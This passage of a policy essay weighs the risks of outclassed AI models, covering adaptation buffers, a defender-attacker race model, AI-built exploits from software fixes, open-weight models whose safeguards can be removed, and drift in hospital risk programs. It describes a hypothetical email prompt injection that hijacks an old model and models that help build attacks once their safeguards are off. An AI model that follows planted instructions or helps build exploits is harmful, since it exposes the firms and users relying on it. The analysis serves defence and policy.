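Toner argues that this lag is useful. Training the best model costs more every year, but matching any given level of capability soon becomes much cheaper. A government that tried to keep a fixed capability from criminals permanently would have to watch more and more people, and its efforts would become less effective. She compares this to a world in which making a nuclear weapon took so little uranium that anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion.

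Toner would instead treat the months before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society knows what is coming and can prepare. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and help power companies improve their computer security. Much of this needs no AI. She also supports modest delays in releasing new capabilities, because they lengthen the buffer.

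On this view, an outclassed model is less worrying than a new one because defenders have had longer to prepare for it. An objection is that many defenders cannot use the time. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites Papadatos of SaferAI, who says that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. CEPS (2026), a European think tank, asks who counts as a defender. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations first, which does little to help a small hospital that was not among them.

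Early results from that programme support the reply. By 22 May 2026 Anthropic had told the maintainers of open-source software about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. The count came only about six weeks after Anthropic announced the model, so maintainers may not have had time to reach many of the other flaws.

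Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, sets out what a head start has to achieve. Defenders must put their protection in place before attackers find an equivalent model and before the general public gets access. Suppose defenders finish at an average rate of *μ* per year, attackers find a substitute at a rate of *λ*, and public release comes after *τ* years. If both times are random, with a constant chance of finishing at any moment, the probability that defenders win the race is

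*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

The fraction is the chance that defenders finish before attackers. The part in brackets is the chance that one of them finishes before public release. The table uses Commey's illustrative value of 0.95 for *λ*, which means attackers need about a year on average.

| Average time defenders need | Chance of success with a 6-month lead | Chance with a 12-month lead |
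|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 84% | 86% |
| 6 months | 52% | 64% |
| 2 years | 18% | 26% |

If defenders need six months on average, doubling their lead raises their chance of success by 12 percentage points, while cutting the time they need to two months raises it by 32. This supports Toner's emphasis on preparation over restriction. It also shows that a lead of about six months, roughly what the measurements suggest, is too short for slow organisations.

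Those organisations can still catch up after the lead has gone. On the same assumptions, a defender that needs two years on average has only an 8% chance of still being unprotected after five years. An old model should therefore become less dangerous for any threat that defenders can deal with permanently. Toner herself doubts that this will always be enough, because the buffer may be too short, the changes may be too hard, or somebody may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

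### Why attackers may ignore old models

A criminal who can download GLM-5.3 for free has little reason to use GLM-5.2. If every copy of GLM-5.2 disappeared, he would probably use GLM-5.3 instead. An attacker's abilities depend mainly on the best model he can get, so an old model adds little danger while better ones are just as easy to get.

Some evidence suggests that criminals do want the strongest models. In May 2026 Google's threat researchers reported that a criminal had used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10000 vulnerabilities* says that the criminal used a frontier model. It also says the attack was used, but Aspen Digital says Google prevented it. One incident cannot establish what most attackers prefer.

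Defenders can also fix the flaws that an old model can find. Firefox's developers fixed 271 flaws after an early version of Mythos Preview searched their code, and Willison (2026) quotes the browser's technology chief, Bobby Holley, as saying that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, had reportedly run several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. An attacker who searched the same code with an older model would probably find nothing.

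Saxe observes in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that AI tools have not so far produced a surge in successful attacks, and that attackers could already break into most networks when they chose to. This is a reason to doubt that any model, old or new, has made much difference yet. But it offers little reassurance about old models, because an attacker does not need the best model to break into an easy target.

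### When a good enough model will do

Most attacks exploit publicly known flaws that the victim has not fixed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Fixing them takes time because companies must test each update and often shut systems down to install it. An attacker therefore needs a model that can turn a published fix into a working attack before the victim installs that fix.

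Mythos Preview could often turn a software fix into a working attack. Given 18 recent Firefox fixes, it built eight working attacks. Given 21 fixes to the core of Windows, it built eight attacks that took full control of the machine, each in under six hours. Epoch AI estimated that its ability to build attacks was about seven months ahead of the previous trend. Epoch was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws, because Anthropic's programme also greatly increased spending on the search.

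By the time Epoch AI published that assessment in June 2026, Anthropic had released a more capable successor, Mythos 5. Mythos Preview had been outclassed in about two months, but it could still do everything it had done in April. Anthropic controls access to Mythos Preview, so its abilities are dangerous mainly if someone steals the weights or an open-weight model gains the same abilities.

Less capable models can build such attacks too. Anthropic found that its public models could do so with their safeguards turned off, though less often than Mythos Preview. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. GLM-5.3 was then months behind the frontier in hacking.

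Defenders may never catch up with an old model. Even if Firefox's developers remove every flaw it can exploit today, programmers will keep making mistakes, and each new fix gives attackers another chance until users install it. Organisations now take a median of 43 days, up from 32, to deal fully with a flaw on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. A model from 2026 could exploit a flaw from 2030 if the flaw were simple enough and the victim were slow to install the fix.

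Attackers may also choose a weaker open-weight model because nobody monitors a downloaded copy and its users can remove its safeguards. The safeguards on the models AISI tested hardly impeded its work, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help build attacks. Open-weight models are also often cheaper. One long run of AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

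New open-weight models have these advantages as much as old ones do. The advantages are good reasons to worry about open-weight models that trail the frontier by six months, but weaker reasons to worry about one that is five years old. An attacker would choose the older model only if it was much cheaper to run or was the only one that fitted on the available computer.

### Flaws that successors have fixed

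An old model can also harm whoever runs it. Suppose a small firm uses a 2024 model to read its email and book appointments. An attacker can try to hijack the model by emailing it hidden instructions, which it may follow as if they came from the firm. The attacker can use the newest tools, but the firm's protection depends partly on how well its old model resists such attacks.

Developers can improve a model's resistance to hijacking in later versions. CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially more robust against hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. A firm that keeps an earlier model does not get these improvements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that businesses building on an open-weight model inherit its flaws.

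An old model's weaknesses are at least more likely to be known, because researchers have had longer to look for them. A careful user can avoid the tasks it fails at. But attackers can read the same research, and a firm that has forgotten which model it uses will not look for warnings about it.

Newer models sometimes behave better than older ones in safety tests, but they can also be harder to oversee, so age alone does not determine which is safer.

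The software around the model can be a more immediate danger than the model itself. Attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, according to Digital Today. Attackers took less than ten hours to exploit a disclosed flaw in Marimo, another program. An owner can usually update such software and keep the old weights. But if the old model works only with an old version of the software, the owner has to choose between making the model work with the new version, replacing the model and leaving a known flaw unpatched.

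### Hospital programs that got worse

An old model can also do harm when nobody is attacking it. Suppose a benefits office uses a model trained in 2024, when the income limit for a payment was $20,000. If the limit has since risen to $22,000, the model may wrongly turn away somebody who earns $21,000. The office can reduce this risk by giving the model the current rules with every application, but only if someone keeps them up to date.

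The best measurements of this kind of harm come from hospitals, where programs much simpler than chatbots estimate patients' risk from their medical records. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines one that the US Veterans Health Administration uses for more than five million people. The program estimates who is likely to die or enter hospital within 90 days. The researchers applied its original formula, based on 2016 data, to records from each year up to 2020 and treated the tenth of patients with the highest estimated risk as flagged.

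| Share of all patients | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and died or entered hospital | 1.82% | 1.42% |
| Flagged, but did neither | 8.17% | 8.57% |
| Not flagged, but died or entered hospital | 1.94% | 1.54% |
| Not flagged, and did neither | 88.05% | 88.45% |
| Correct in total | 89.87% | 89.87% |

The proportion of flags that were right fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which amounts to 18,288 more false alarms, according to the study. Fewer veterans died or entered hospital in the later period, but the program still flagged a tenth of them, so more of its flags were bound to be wrong. The total number of errors did not change because the extra false alarms cancelled out the fall in missed cases.

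Kolla and colleagues found no significant change before the Covid-19 pandemic, so the program did not decline steadily with age. It still caught about 48% of the patients who died or entered hospital, nearly the same share as before, but its flags had become less useful. The health service also used the flags to check whether high-risk patients were receiving palliative care. Among flagged patients who did receive it, the share of false alarms rose from 61% in 2018 to 69% in 2020, which made that check less reliable.

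*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models, but all four got worse. One ranked patients by their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.80 before deployment, 0.79 in the first six months and 0.75 after that.

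Its estimates of each patient's risk went wrong sooner. Kopanitsa measured their accuracy with a calibration slope, which should be 1 and drops below it when high estimates are too high and low ones too low. The slope fell from 0.99 to 0.86 in the first six months and then to 0.69. Staff who checked only the ranking would have missed the early decline, even though wrong estimates can change which patients trigger an alert.

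The decline was more closely associated with missing and late data than with changes in the patients. Hospitals can monitor missing data immediately, whereas the outcome may take weeks to confirm. The study covers one organisation and does not name the systems, so it cannot show how common the problem is. *High Time for Pathology AI* describes such decline as possible but not inevitable. It cites a study that found deterioration in 91% of 128 combinations of models and data, but warns against applying that figure to medical products.

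Replacing an outclassed model would not necessarily solve this problem, because a better model can also decline if the hospital changes how it records data. An old model can remain reliable if the conditions it works in stay the same. Continued monitoring matters more than replacement. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* reports that many institutions use AI without a sustainable way of monitoring it.

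### What incident reports would have to record

To find out whether old models cause more than their share of harm, investigators would need to record the exact version and release date of the model used in each incident, not just that an attacker used "open-source AI". They would also need to know whether somebody had trained the model further or removed its safeguards, and whether the fault lay in the model or in the software around it.

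The number of incidents also has to be compared with how much people use old models. If versions more than two years old accounted for 2% of use and 10% of incidents (both invented figures), they would be involved in about 5.4 times as many incidents as newer versions for the same amount of use. Nobody can yet do this calculation properly because there is no count of private copies.

Investigators of an attack should also ask whether the attacker could have obtained a newer model just as easily. If so, withdrawing the old one would probably not have prevented the attack. If attackers repeatedly chose old models because they cost less or ran on ordinary computers, there would be much more reason to worry about old models. Records of how quickly hospitals and other slow defenders install fixes would show whether the delay before a capability spreads gives them any real protection.

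Ordinary errors are easier to study. A hospital could run last year's records through its old model and a proposed replacement, and compare their outputs with what happened to the patients. It would then know whether the old model was still good enough for that hospital, without waiting for an accident.
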